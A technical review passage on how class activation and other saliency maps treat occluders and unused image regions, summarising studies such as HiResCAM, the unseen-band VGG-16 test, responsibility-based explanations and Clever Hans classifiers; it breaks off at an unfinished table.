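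Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all cells of a feature map. This loses nothing in networks that suit class activation mapping (CAM), the older method that Grad-CAM generalises. These networks average each feature map over all its cells and compute the class score as a weighted sum of the averages, so they treat all cells alike. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, list ResNet, DenseNet and GoogLeNet as examples. VGG-16 instead feeds the cells into fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for each cell. It can therefore use a feature at the top of the image and ignore the same feature at the bottom, a difference that averaging the gradient can hide.

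### An example with two cells

Suppose a network has a single feature map with two cells, whose values are 1 and 2. The table compares three classifiers that weight these cells differently. The last column shows Draelos and Carin's HiResCAM, which multiplies each cell by its own gradient instead of the average gradient.

| Weights of the two cells | Score | Average weight | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
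| 2, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| 3, −1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 2 | 3, 0 |

Grad-CAM produces the same map for all three classifiers, but the map is correct only for the second. For the first classifier, the unused cell is twice as bright as the cell that produced the entire score. For the third, the brightest cell is the one that lowers the score.

Choosing the weight differently would not help, because any single weight multiplies both cells and leaves the second twice as large as the first. XGrad-CAM, for example, counts active cells more heavily in the average. For the first classifier, its weight is (1 × 2 + 2 × 0) / 3 = 2/3, so the map is 2/3 and 4/3. These add up to the score of 2, as conservation requires, but two thirds of the score still goes to a cell that the classifier ignores.

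Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, estimate how much the averaging can lose. Averaging describes the gradients of all feature maps with a single flat spatial pattern. They prove that this pattern never captures more of the gradient than the best single pattern, which captured only 30–35% of the gradient's squared size on real images. They also point out that in networks with global average pooling, averaging loses nothing only at the layer directly before the pooling. At earlier layers the gradient can vary from cell to cell, and averaging discards the variation.

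### A network cut off from part of the image

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) give the clearest evidence that class activation maps can mark regions a trained network does not use. They republished the main results in 2025 as an extended abstract under the same title.

They begin with a theorem about an untrained network, which has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, a pooling step and one linear layer. The linear layer's weights for the lower half of the feature maps are zero, so apart from a narrow border the lower half of the image can't affect the output. All other weights are random, with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. If $V$ is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM score of a cell satisfies

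$$\mathbb{E}[L_{ij}] \ \ge\ \frac{V-20}{\sqrt V}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\;\lVert m\rVert_2$$

The feature maps have $h \times w$ cells before pooling and $h' \times w'$ after it. The patch of the image that determines a cell's value is $m$. Only $m$ varies from cell to cell, so the bound is positive wherever the patch is not completely black, and equally bright patches get the same bound in the used and unused halves.

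This result is weaker than it may seem, because it describes an average over many random networks. With random weights, the weighted sum in a cell is as likely to be negative as positive. Grad-CAM sets the negative sums to zero, so the average is positive even though a given cell stays dark in about half of the networks. Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe the focus on initialisation as the main limitation, and they went on to test a trained network.

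For this, they removed the last pooling step of VGG-16 and permanently set to zero the weights that connect the lowest 9 of the 14 rows of cells to the fully connected layers. The five remaining rows also depend on pixels further down, because every convolution combines neighbouring values. Only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, which make up 24% of the image, cannot influence the output. After training on ImageNet, the network had the correct class among its top five answers for 87.0% of the validation images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the zeroed weights. They attribute the small loss to ImageNet photographs usually having the object in the centre.

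They then made two sets of test images, each with one image for each of 100 animal classes. In the first set, STACK-MIX, the top 170 rows of pixels come from one photograph and the bottom 54 from another photograph of the same class. For the second, STACK-GEN, they used an image generator to draw one animal on top of another of the same kind, then cropped the results so that one animal was mostly inside the unseen band.

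For each saliency map, they divided the size of the values in the band by the size of all values in the map, where "size" means the square root of the sum of squares. The correct result is 0. A uniform map would score 49, not 24, because of the square root. These are the average results, multiplied by 100:

| Method | What determines the weight of a feature map | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
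| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Average of the positive gradients, adjusted with higher derivatives | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | Average gradient, with more influence for active cells | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Score-CAM | Score after masking the image with the feature map | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | Fall in the score after setting the feature map to zero | 21.0 | 20.8 |
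| Opti-CAM | Search for the weights that give the masked image the highest score | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | Main pattern in the feature maps, regardless of class | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | None; each cell has its own gradient | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Every method with a single weight per feature map marked the unseen band. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM did so although they use no gradients, which confirms that the single weight is at fault, not how a method calculates it. Eigen-CAM did slightly worse than a uniform map. Grad-CAM scored 22.7, with a standard deviation of 13.4 between images, so on average about 7% of its map's squared brightness fell in the band. This is well below a uniform map's 24%, so Grad-CAM did favour the upper part of the image. Blur from enlargement can't explain the marks, because the lowest row of cells that the classifier uses ends about 90 pixels above the band.

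*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) reports the same fault in grids of images with disconnected parts. Grad-CAM also marked a second image of the class, even though that image could not affect the score.

### Why HiResCAM leaves the band dark

HiResCAM avoids the fault because the gradient is exactly zero in every cell that the classifier does not use, so multiplying it by the cell's value also gives zero. HiResCAM is also correct for the cells that the classifier does use if the network has only one fully connected layer after the last convolutional layer. The class score is then a sum of products of weights and cell values plus a constant, and the HiResCAM map shows exactly these products, added up over the feature maps. Draelos and Carin offer no such guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers,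 such as VGG-16. In those networks, HiResCAM is gradient times input, applied to feature maps instead of pixels, and a saturated unit can still hide a feature that the class score depends on.

Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps from a modified ResNet-34, for which the guarantee holds. For most classes, the workers judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, rounder and more focused on the object, so the less faithful map looked more plausible. For dogs, the workers judged Grad-CAM more focused in 53% of comparisons and HiResCAM in 26%. Draelos and Carin suggest that Grad-CAM tends to expand the marked area beyond what the network used, and so covers more of the object. If flowers hide part of the object, the expanded area could just as easily cover the flowers.

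*endoExplain* (2026) compared maps from different methods on the same 172 colonoscopy images, all of which the classifier scored highly as showing a polyp. The brightest point of the map missed the polyp in 50.6% of images with Grad-CAM, 5.8% with HiResCAM and 4.1% with Eigen-CAM. Eigen-CAM was therefore among the best methods at finding polyps, although it was the worst in the unseen-band test. This is possible because it marks whatever dominates the feature maps, whether or not the classifier uses it, and that may well be the polyp.

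### Which pixels does a cell stand for?

In the unseen-band test, HiResCAM's maps were blank over the lower 61% of the image, although only the lowest 24% was cut off from the output. Pixels in the 37% in between could affect the score, but the map could not mark them. HiResCAM assigns their influence to cells higher up, because a cell's value depends on many pixels outside the square it covers in the enlarged map.

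Kim, Koo and colleagues (2020) measured this dependence for the last feature maps of VGG-16 in *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field*. They averaged the gradient of a cell with respect to the pixels over various images and found that it closely follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 32 pixels horizontally and 33 vertically. Each cell in a 14-by-14 grid occupies a square of only 16 by 16 pixels, so if the bell curve is accurate, 4% of the cell's sensitivity lies inside its own square. A cell in the middle of the petals can therefore be active because of feathers 30 pixels away. The influence fades with distance, though, and *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows that it is concentrated in a fraction of the area that could in theory affect the cell.

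Enlarging the map adds a second, smaller blur. If one cell is bright and its neighbours are dark, bilinear interpolation leaves half the brightness at the edge of the cell's square, and the brightness falls to zero 8 pixels further out. Kim, Koo and colleagues argue that this blur is unrelated to which pixels the cell depends on, and propose spreading each cell's value over the image according to the measured bell curve instead. The bright areas in the resulting maps tend to be wider, so flowers next to the comb might become brighter, but the blur would at least reflect how imprecisely a cell locates its evidence.

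The size of the cells also limits how small a visible part the map can reliably locate. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues estimate that a target must cover about four cells, two in each direction, for the map's brightest point, or peak, to fall on it reliably. That is 2% of the image on a 14-by-14 grid and 8% on a 7-by-7 grid. If only the rooster's comb shows between the flowers and it fills 5% of the photograph, the peak of a 7-by-7 map could land on the petals whatever the weights are. In their experiments, combining the last layer with a finer one raised the share of peaks on the target by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects, but by only 1 point for the largest.

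### Why the flowers might be bright

A class activation map can thus highlight flowers in front of a rooster even if the class score doesn't depend on them. One cause is blur from the visible parts of the bird, which HiResCAM doesn't remove.

The flowers may also activate a feature that the network uses elsewhere in the image. Suppose a feature map responds to jagged red shapes, and the flowers are red. A VGG network might use this feature mainly in the upper half of the image, where combs usually appear. Red flowers near the bottom would then be bright in the Grad-CAM map but have little or no effect on the rooster score. A ResNet weights all cells of the last layer equally, so the same flowers would raise the score. The map would then correctly mark them, because the network would be responding to the petals as it does to a comb.

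The unseen-band experiment doesn't show how often this happens with real occluders. An ordinary VGG network has no band of weights fixed at zero and can use every part of the image, so its gradients will differ less sharply between cells. The band in the test images also contained an animal of the same class as the rest of the image, which is especially likely to activate the features that matter for that class. Flowers or a fence would probably activate fewer of them. *OASIC* (Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt, 2026) reports that activation maps of cars behind vegetation and rubble often shift towards the occluder, but the network there can use the whole image, so the shift may correctly reflect what the network uses.

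Gijzen and colleagues used a vision transformer, where it is less clear what a class activation map represents. Vision transformers don't end in convolutional feature maps, so researchers must choose which internal values to use and how to arrange them as a grid. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of published adaptations, found that some papers don't identify the values used. In others, researchers multiply attention weights by their gradients and call the result Grad-CAM, although they never average gradients into one weight per feature map. The unseen-band results don't apply directly to such maps, and a bright occluder in one of them is hard to interpret unless the paper explains how the map was made.

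## What have tests on photographs with occluders found?

Few researchers have measured how much of a saliency map falls on an occluder, and those who did usually added the occluder themselves. In the newest of these tests, the pixels that gradient-based methods ranked highest overlapped the occluder at least as much as randomly chosen pixels probably would have.

Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021) ran the first such test in *Explanations for Occluded Images*, where they wrote that nobody had yet studied how partial occlusion affects explanation methods. They covered parts of the object in ImageNet photographs and recorded which pixels they had covered. They called the resulting dataset Photo Bombing, and proposed that a good explanation should not overlap the occluder at all.

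An "explanation" here is a set of pixels rather than a whole map. Chockler and colleagues derive it from a ranking of the pixels by starting with a fully masked image and uncovering pixels in order of rank until the classifier outputs its original label again. They then measure the size of this set and how much of it lies on the occluder.

### The responsibility score

Their own method ranks pixels by *responsibility*, a measure of causation from earlier work by Chockler and Joseph Halpern. Masking a pixel and checking whether the predicted class changes often fails to show whether the pixel matters, because some other part of the image is enough for the same prediction. Responsibility avoids this problem by allowing other pixels to be masked first.

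A pixel counts as a cause of the prediction if there is a set of other pixels with two properties. Masking the set, or any part of it, leaves the class unchanged, but masking the set and the pixel together changes it. If the smallest such set has $k$ pixels, the responsibility is

$$r = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

Suppose a network can recognise the rooster from either its comb or its wattle, and that each is a single pixel. Masking the comb changes the class only if the wattle is already masked, so $k = 1$ and the comb has a responsibility of 1/2. If the network needed both parts, masking either one would change the class, and each would have a responsibility of 1. Flowers that never affect the class have a responsibility of 0.

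Finding the exact values is NP-complete, so for a photograph it would take far too long. Chockler and colleagues approximate them by repeated subdivision:

1. Cut the image into four rectangles at random.
2. Run the classifier on the 15 combinations of masked and visible rectangles, and work out the responsibility of each rectangle.
3. Discard the rectangles with no responsibility, cut each of the others into four, and repeat.
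4. Stop when the rectangles are less than a tenth as high or wide as the image, or when all four have the same responsibility.
5. Divide each rectangle's responsibility evenly among its pixels.
6. Do all of this for 50 random starting partitions and average the results.

The search works only if the important pixels lie in rectangles that are important as a whole. Chockler and colleagues report that this held in their experiments. On 4-by-4-pixel images, where they could compute the exact answer, the approximation found an optimal explanation more than 96% of the time.

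One example is a bus with something in front of its middle. A single starting partition gave only a coarse map. With more partitions, the map highlighted parts of the bus but not the occluder. Most other methods had been developed on photographs of fully visible objects, where the evidence usually forms one connected area. An occluder can easily split that area in two.

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) later defines responsibility differently, as 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient set of pixels that contains the pixel. This reverses the values in the rooster example, where the comb now gets 1 if it is enough by itself and 1/2 if the network also needs the wattle. (The paper's pseudocode still computes $1/(k+1)$.) Flowers that make no difference get 0 under both definitions.

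### Results with and without an occluder

Chockler and colleagues compared their method with seven others on Photo Bombing. Four were integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and RAP, a variant of relevance propagation. The other three mask parts of the image. RISE averages the classifier's output over many random masks, Extremal searches for the most effective mask of a given area, and DC-SBFL ranks pixels with statistics borrowed from software debugging.

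More than 60% of the responsibility explanations did not touch the occluder, about 20 percentage points better than RISE, which came second. The responsibility explanations were also consistently smaller than those of the other tools. The results for the gradient-based methods appear only as curves in a figure.

The two versions of the paper differ on one finding. The first, *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kroening and Sun, 2021), reports that explanations from the older tool DeepCover were smaller than those from RISE but overlapped the occluder much more. The later version says nearly the same about the new responsibility method, which can't be right because the same paragraph reports that this method's explanations overlapped the occluder least. The later version renamed the tools (DeepCover became DC-SBFL), so somebody probably substituted the wrong name.

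A comparison on pictures without partial occlusion makes the poor results of the gradient-based methods harder to interpret. In the "Roaming Panda" images, a red panda is pasted into a photograph and nothing covers it. Chockler and colleagues counted a panda as found if the overlap between explanation and panda was more than half of the area that the two covered together:

| Method | Pandas found |
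|---|---|
| RAP | 91.0% |
| DC-SBFL | 76.7% |
| Responsibility | 72.3% |
| Extremal | 70.7% |
| RISE | 55.8% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 53.8% |
| Guided backpropagation | 20.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 12.2% |

Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did badly even when the whole panda was visible, so the occluders alone don't explain their weak results on Photo Bombing. But the ranking of the other tools did depend on partial occlusion. DC-SBFL was clearly better than RISE at finding pandas, but it overlapped the occluders more.

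The panda test can also count a minimal explanation as a failure. This would happen, for example, if the network could identify the panda from its face alone, the face made up a fifth of the panda, and the explanation marked exactly the face.

Chockler and colleagues also used partly occluded photographs from MS-COCO and a network designed for partly hidden objects. Nobody had recorded where the occluders were, so they could only compare the sizes of the explanations. The responsibility explanations covered less than 13% of the pixels on average, and those of DC-SBFL covered 37.8%. A smaller explanation includes fewer unnecessary pixels, but it could still lie on the occluder.

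### A newer test with three networks

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, whose journal version appeared in June 2026, repeats the Photo Bombing test with newer networks and gives the overlap in numbers. The responsibility method is now a tool called ReX. This time the researchers turned every method's ranking into an explanation in the same way, by uncovering pixels until the original class returned. The table gives the share of each explanation that fell on the occluder, and the size of the explanation for one network:

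| Method | On the occluder, ResNet-50 | On the occluder, vision transformer | On the occluder, ConvNeXt | Share of the image, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3% | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| KernelSHAP | 8% | 8% | 8% | 66% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 9% | not tested | not tested | 24% |
| LIME | 11% | 11% | 11% | 5% |
| Integrated gradients | 12% | 11% | 12% | 42% |
| RISE | 12% | 11% | 10% | 8% |
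| Integrated gradients averaged over noisy copies | 13% | 12% | 12% | 16% |
| GradientSHAP | 15% | 12% | 15% | 30% |
| Grad-CAM | 15% | 8% | 13% | 5% |

(KernelSHAP and GradientSHAP estimate Shapley values, which average a pixel's effect over the orders in which pixels could be added.)

The paper doesn't give the share of the image that the occluders cover, so 12% could be high or low, but another result allows a rough estimate. The researchers measured the network's average confidence while they added pixels in order of rank, and again while they removed them. A random ranking would give the same average both ways, and KernelSHAP's averages were nearly the same, at 0.25 and 0.26 on ResNet-50 and 0.37 both times on the vision transformer. If KernelSHAP's ranking was close to random, its 8% is about what chance would give, and the occluders covered roughly 8% of the average image.

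By that standard, only ReX clearly avoided the occluder. Layer-wise relevance propagation overlapped it at close to the chance level, and integrated gradients somewhat more. Grad-CAM's overlap was almost twice the chance level on ResNet-50. On the vision transformer its overlap was at chance, but its ranking there was also little better than random.

An overlap above chance does not prove that the occluder raised the saliency there. If the occluders lie on or near the object, any method that concentrates on that part of the image will overlap them more than a random ranking does. A better test would compare the maps for the same photograph with and without the planted patch. If the region became brighter when the patch was added, the patch would be the cause.

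The percentages also don't show how much of the occluder each method marked, which differed widely. Integrated gradients needed 42% of the image before the model predicted the class again, so the marked part of the occluder covered about 5% of the image, more than half of a typical occluder. For Grad-CAM it covered about 0.7% of the image, less than a tenth of the occluder. These figures are rough because they are products of averages, but someone looking at the two explanations would be unlikely to judge them equally bad.

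### Does the design favour some methods?

Uncovering pixels on a masked image favors methods that work by masking. The brightest pixels of a gradient map are usually scattered, and scattered pixels on a uniform background don't look much like a bird. The classifier then needs many more pixels before it labels the image "rooster" again, and some of these will lie on the occluder. So a gradient map could describe the effect of small changes perfectly and still do badly. This can't fully explain ReX's lead, though, because LIME and RISE also work by masking and had an overlap of 10% to 12%.

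The colour of the occluders could matter too. The researchers describe them as black in their account of the experiments, but mention patches of random colours earlier in the paper. If the masking fill is also black, masking a rectangle that lies entirely inside a black occluder changes nothing, so the rectangle has a responsibility of zero however the network responds to black patches. The paper describes the fill only as a "predefined masking value". In the 2021 experiments, varying the fill from black to white changed the average overlap by less than 4%, so the effect may be small.

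The choice of photographs makes the test easier than ordinary use. In the newer version, the researchers placed the occluders so that the network's prediction stayed the same, which makes it plausible that the network didn't need the covered part. But this excludes every photograph in which the occluder changes the prediction, where people would most want to know what went wrong.

Flat patches are also unusual in photographs. The researchers reply that such a picture is "a perfectly valid image", because covering one part of a scene doesn't alter the pixels elsewhere. That is true, but it doesn't show how a network reacts to a shape it rarely saw in training. A sharp-edged patch might get a large gradient where a fence or a hand would not, or the reverse.

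Saliency methods can assign attribution to a patch that is useless for the task. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) placed a random patch in images and added up the absolute attribution inside it, which should have been close to zero. The total was small for DeepLIFT and the paper's own method, RectGrad, but more than trivial for every other method tested.

Chockler and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits in the first version of their paper. They had to use size and overlap as substitutes for a known correct explanation because hardly any test images come with one. They also warn that their settings may be overfitted and that a tool they didn't test might do better.

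### Grey covers, foliage and rubble

Tests with plain patches probably understate the problem for activation maps. Gijzen and colleagues partly covered photographs from Stanford Cars, a collection with 196 types of car, using irregular shapes generated from smooth random noise. They filled the same shapes with either uniform grey or cut-outs of real vegetation, smoke or rubble, which separates the effect of a cover's pattern from the effect of hiding part of the car.

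The classifier combined DINOv2, a large pretrained vision transformer, with a small network that predicted the type of car. The maps came from EigenGrad-CAM, which weights the last layer's activations by their gradients and extracts the main pattern. The map of the uncovered photograph served as a reference. The maps stayed mostly on the visible parts of the car when the covers were grey, but often moved to the cover when it was vegetation or rubble.

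The accuracy curves follow the same order. A classifier trained only on uncovered cars became less accurate as the covers grew, and textured covers reduced its accuracy more than grey ones. Vegetation and rubble reduced it more than smoke. Since the covers hid the same parts of the car, the extra loss of accuracy must come from their pattern.

Gijzen and colleagues then used this to improve the classifier. Their system, OASIC, detects regions that don't resemble the uncovered cars in its reference images and paints them grey. It also estimates how much of the picture is covered and selects a classifier trained for that amount. Measured by the area under the accuracy curve, OASIC scored 18.5 points more than a classifier trained on cars behind vegetation and 23.7 points more than one trained on uncovered cars. Painting a region grey adds no information about the car, so any gain from it must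 come from removing the distracting pattern. But selecting the classifier also contributed, so the 18.5 points can't all be attributed to removing the distraction.

These curves make it more likely that the maps reflect something real about the network, because the foliage evidently affects its predictions. But the maps themselves are weak evidence, since Gijzen and colleagues show only a few examples and report no score for how much of each map falls on the cover. Such a score would have been easy to add, because they made the covers and knew exactly which pixels the covers occupied.

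If the occluder's pattern matters as much for other methods, testing them with black patches will make them look better than they would on a photograph of a rooster behind flowers. Patterned occluders may also get larger pixel-level gradients than plain ones, but the car experiment doesn't test this because it uses activation maps, which are computed from the network's last layer.

### Partly hidden objects in street scenes

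For networks that label every pixel of a street scene, the evidence concerns the surroundings of the partly hidden object. *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation* (Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that keeps one object visible, masks everything around it, and searches for the smallest part of the surroundings that must be restored for the network to label the object as confidently as it did before masking. Because the resulting map covers only the surroundings, it can mark an occluder but never the object.

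According to the supplement, the maps for partly hidden objects in the Cityscapes street photographs tend to be brighter along the object's entire contour. One picture contains two objects of similar size and pose against a similar background, and only one is partly hidden. The comparison is neat, but the observation rests on a couple of pictures, with no count or score to support it.

One interpretation is that a network relies more on the surroundings when less of the object is visible. The brightness ran along the whole contour, not only the side with the occluder, so the occluder itself doesn't seem to have had a special effect. The network may simply have needed information about where the object ended.

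Hoyer and colleagues also adapted the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients to the task, and compared them on artificial images of a digit in front of two background textures, one above the other. For one digit, a particular texture always appeared in one of the two halves, and the network learned to use it. More than 90% of the masking method's marks on the background were in the correct half, compared with about 50% for the three gradient methods, which is no better than guessing.

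For the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the result depended heavily on the texture. With some textures, most of the marks fell in the wrong half. Hoyer and colleagues attribute this to these methods' sensitivity to fine patterns. A leafy or striped occluder might therefore stand out in such maps whether or not the network uses it, but the textures they tested were backgrounds and hid nothing.

### Scarves, sunglasses and crowds

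In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) studied face recognition networks that decide whether two photographs show the same person. They used the AR Face collection, which includes photographs of people wearing scarves or sunglasses, so the occluders did not have to be pasted on.

Their method changes a photograph in up to 500 small steps, recomputing the gradient at each one, and then marks the pixels that changed most. It produces one map from steps that lower the network's similarity score for the two faces, which shows what supports the match, and another from steps that raise the score, which shows what prevents a better match.

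When a scarf covered the mouth, the first map marked the eyes and forehead but not the mouth. The second map marked the mouth region in both photographs of the pair. This test closely resembles the argument about the rooster and the flowers, but it uses a real occluder and computed maps.

An ordinary map of absolute gradients cannot separate changes that raise the similarity from changes that lower it. FAME's two maps would be identical after a single step, because the gradient for raising the similarity is the gradient for lowering it with the opposite sign, and the method drops the signs. The maps can differ only because the gradient changes over the following steps.

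Zhang and Günther show the scarf result in a figure but don't score the overlap with the scarf. They do measure how well the first map identifies pixels that the network needs, by deleting pixels from photographs with scarves in order of rank and averaging the network's accuracy during the deletion. Lower accuracy means a better map. Their largest network averaged 55.1% with FAME, 55.5% with the masking method CorrRISE and 69.5% with Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's poor result is not surprising, since these face networks don't average their feature maps over all positions.

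*Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks* (2025) comes closer to scoring things worn on the face. In its breakdown by region, eyeglasses appear to make up 0.4% of all pixels but 1.3% to 1.5% of the highest-ranked ones, and hats 2.2% of all pixels but only 0.9% to 1.4% of the highest-ranked. Glasses sit over the eyes and hats mostly over hair, so an occluder's position may matter more than the fact that it hides something. The study was not designed to test this, and glasses usually leave the eyes visible.

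In *You Only Explain Once*, Kelly, Chockler and colleagues (2023) scored an activation map for YOLO, a detector that draws a box around each object it finds, by counting the bright pixels outside the boxes. An occluder in front of an object lies at least partly inside the object's box, so bright pixels there are counted as correct.

Kelly and colleagues also adapted the responsibility method to detectors and encountered a form of the occluder problem. When a small box with high responsibility overlapped a larger one, pixels from the small object tended to enter the explanation of the large one. If a detector finds both a dog and the sofa behind it, for example, the explanation for "sofa" could include the dog. The researchers solved this by treating the boxes as separate layers. This works only if the detector also finds the occluder, and a detector with no class for flowers won't find a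 bunch of flowers.

In a crowd, the occluder often belongs to the same class as the target. *DensePed-Lite* (2026), which describes a detector for partly hidden pedestrians, presents activation maps that stay concentrated on each person even when only a fraction of the body is visible. In maps from the detector it was built to improve, neighbouring pedestrians merge into one blob. The paper presents the sharper maps as consistent with its better detection rates but does not score them. A highlight on the person in front is valid evidence for the class "pedestrian" but not for the particular pedestrian behind, so an overlap score for crowds would have to be computed separately for each person.

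## When does a marked occluder reveal what the network is really doing?

Overlap scores count every mark on an occluder as an error. This is fair only if the network's output doesn't depend on the occluder. If it does, a faithful map should mark it. There are four main ways this can happen:

- The occluder supports the class because the two often appear together, like a feeder in front of a hummingbird.
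- It lowers the score of the class, like a person in front of the water in a picture of a boat.
- It supports a rival class, like daisies in front of a rooster.
- It is the labelled object itself, like a chain-link fence in front of an animal.

A network can also use smoke or glare to correct for its effect on the image, as with suppressor variables. A map of absolute gradients can look the same in all of these cases, and also when the occluder has no effect beyond hiding what is behind it.

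### Objects that often appear with the class

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for spurious features, which networks associate with a class although they aren't part of the object. They split each class score into components that varied between training images, and a person inspected ten components per class. They found 322 spurious features in 233 classes. One component for "hummingbird" responded to bird feeders, which were visible in 15% of the class's training images and partly visible in another 15%. Four networks also classified photographs of a feeder with no bird as "hummingbird". If a feeder hides part of a hummingbird, bright pixels on the feeder in a saliency map may therefore show that the network really does rely on it.

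Some of the photographs showed bees on a feeder, and the networks still classified them as "hummingbird", although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. The feeder is evidence for "hummingbird", which competes with "bee".

Using context is not always a defect. *Improving Classification of Occluded Objects through Scene Context* (2025) reports higher precision and recall for partly hidden objects when the classifier also used information about the scene. Neuhaus and colleagues call a feature harmful only if it triggers the class by itself. A saliency map for a picture that contains both the feeder and the bird can't show whether the feeder alone would trigger the class.

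### The "Clever Hans" study

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching its trainer's reactions. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* looks for classifiers that also get the right answer for a bad reason. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 classes. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises local edge patterns and adds up evidence from them. The other was a deep network pretrained on ImageNet. The two detected horses almost equally well, with average precisions of 80.5% and 81.6% respectively.

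However, layer-wise relevance propagation produced very different maps for the two classifiers. The deep network's maps marked the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's often marked the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, it classified the picture as a horse. Removing the tag hardly affected the deep network.

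Unlike the tag, the hurdles in many of the pictures can hide the horse. To find such patterns without reading thousands of maps, the researchers shrank the maps and grouped similar ones by computer. One group contained pictures in which the Fisher vector classifier relied on hurdles and other signs of a riding competition. The deep network's maps marked the horses and the riders' knees, not the hurdles, even though it also found more of the horses when a hurdle was present. It probably did so because pictures with hurdles tend to show the horse from the front in mid-jump. The same occluder can therefore support the class in one classifier and have no effect in another. The evidence for the deep network is weaker than the evidence for the tag, though, because nobody edited out the hurdles.

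The Fisher vector classifier relied mainly on water to classify pictures as "boat". A person who blocked the view of the water rather than the boat received strongly negative relevance, even though people appear in almost a third of the boat pictures. In the deep network's maps, people on boats often received positive relevance.

### Newer models

Later models have the same weakness, though not always for the same cues. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on image features from models that learn without class labels. CLIP, which learns by matching images to text, relied partly on a logo in pictures of garbage trucks. Its accuracy on eight kinds of truck fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when every picture had the logo. On pictures of fish, CLIP and two other models, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, responded to the people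 rather than the fish. If a saliency map for one of these models marked the angler in a photograph of someone holding a fish, it would correctly show that the model was relying on the person.

Models that answer questions about images also depend on context. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) compared pictures with and without the objects that usually accompany a target. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, recognised the target in 88.0% of everyday photographs with the strongest such cue and in 67.6% without it. Llama-3.2 recognised fire hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes but 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. The effects were large in all five models tested, including the newer Qwen-3.5-9B. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) reports that models were good at rejecting random absent objects but worse at rejecting ones that would fit the scene. These experiments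 show that reliance on context persists, but they don't show whether a saliency map would reveal it, because they measured only the models' answers.

### When the occluder is the labelled object

ImageNet has a class for chain-link fences, so a fence in front of a dog is an occluder for the class "dog" but the target for the class "chain-link fence". *CAMERAS* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2021) presents activation maps of chain-link fences from two networks. The maps concentrate on the individual knots, while maps for the similar-looking class "swing" follow larger pieces of chain. A map that marks the knots in front of the dog may be correct if it explains "chain-link fence".

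The label in the data set doesn't always settle which object is the target. According to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), ImageNet's annotators only checked whether one proposed label fitted, and were told to ignore other objects. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) shows a photograph labelled "picket fence" in which a groom and a gown are far more prominent than the fence.

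*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. It found that 33.3% have more than one valid label and that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, including 3.8% of images that contain no ImageNet object. It also reports that the original label usually depends on the search query that retrieved the image, and often doesn't name the dominant object. Someone who computes a saliency map for the label "picket fence" and expects it to mark the groom would wrongly blame the map for marking the fence.

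It therefore helps to compute maps for both the predicted class and the labelled class. *Grad-CAM* did this for images that VGG-16 misclassified and attributed some of the errors to ambiguous labels.

### What the sign of the gradient adds

*A matter of attitude* (Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda, 2023) keeps the gradient signs that most maps discard, to separate pixels that should be brighter to raise the score from those that should be darker. The positive map shows only gradients above zero, and the negative map shows only the size of those below zero. Both maps use the largest value among the three colours, so a petal can appear in both if more red and less blue would raise the score.

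They also compare gradients across classes. Their *active* map keeps a gradient only if it is higher for the predicted class than for every other class, and their *inactive* map only if it is lower. Suppose that brightening a petal raises the rooster score at a rate of 2 and the daisy score at a rate of 5. The positive map for "rooster" marks the petal, but the active map leaves it out because brightening it would raise the daisy score more.

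Llorente and colleagues tested the maps on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes. They turned pixels black or white in order of rank and recorded how often the network kept its original prediction. These are some of the areas under the resulting curves, where lower is better:

| Network and images | Black: absolute | Black: positive | Black: active | White: absolute | White: negative | White: inactive |
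|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
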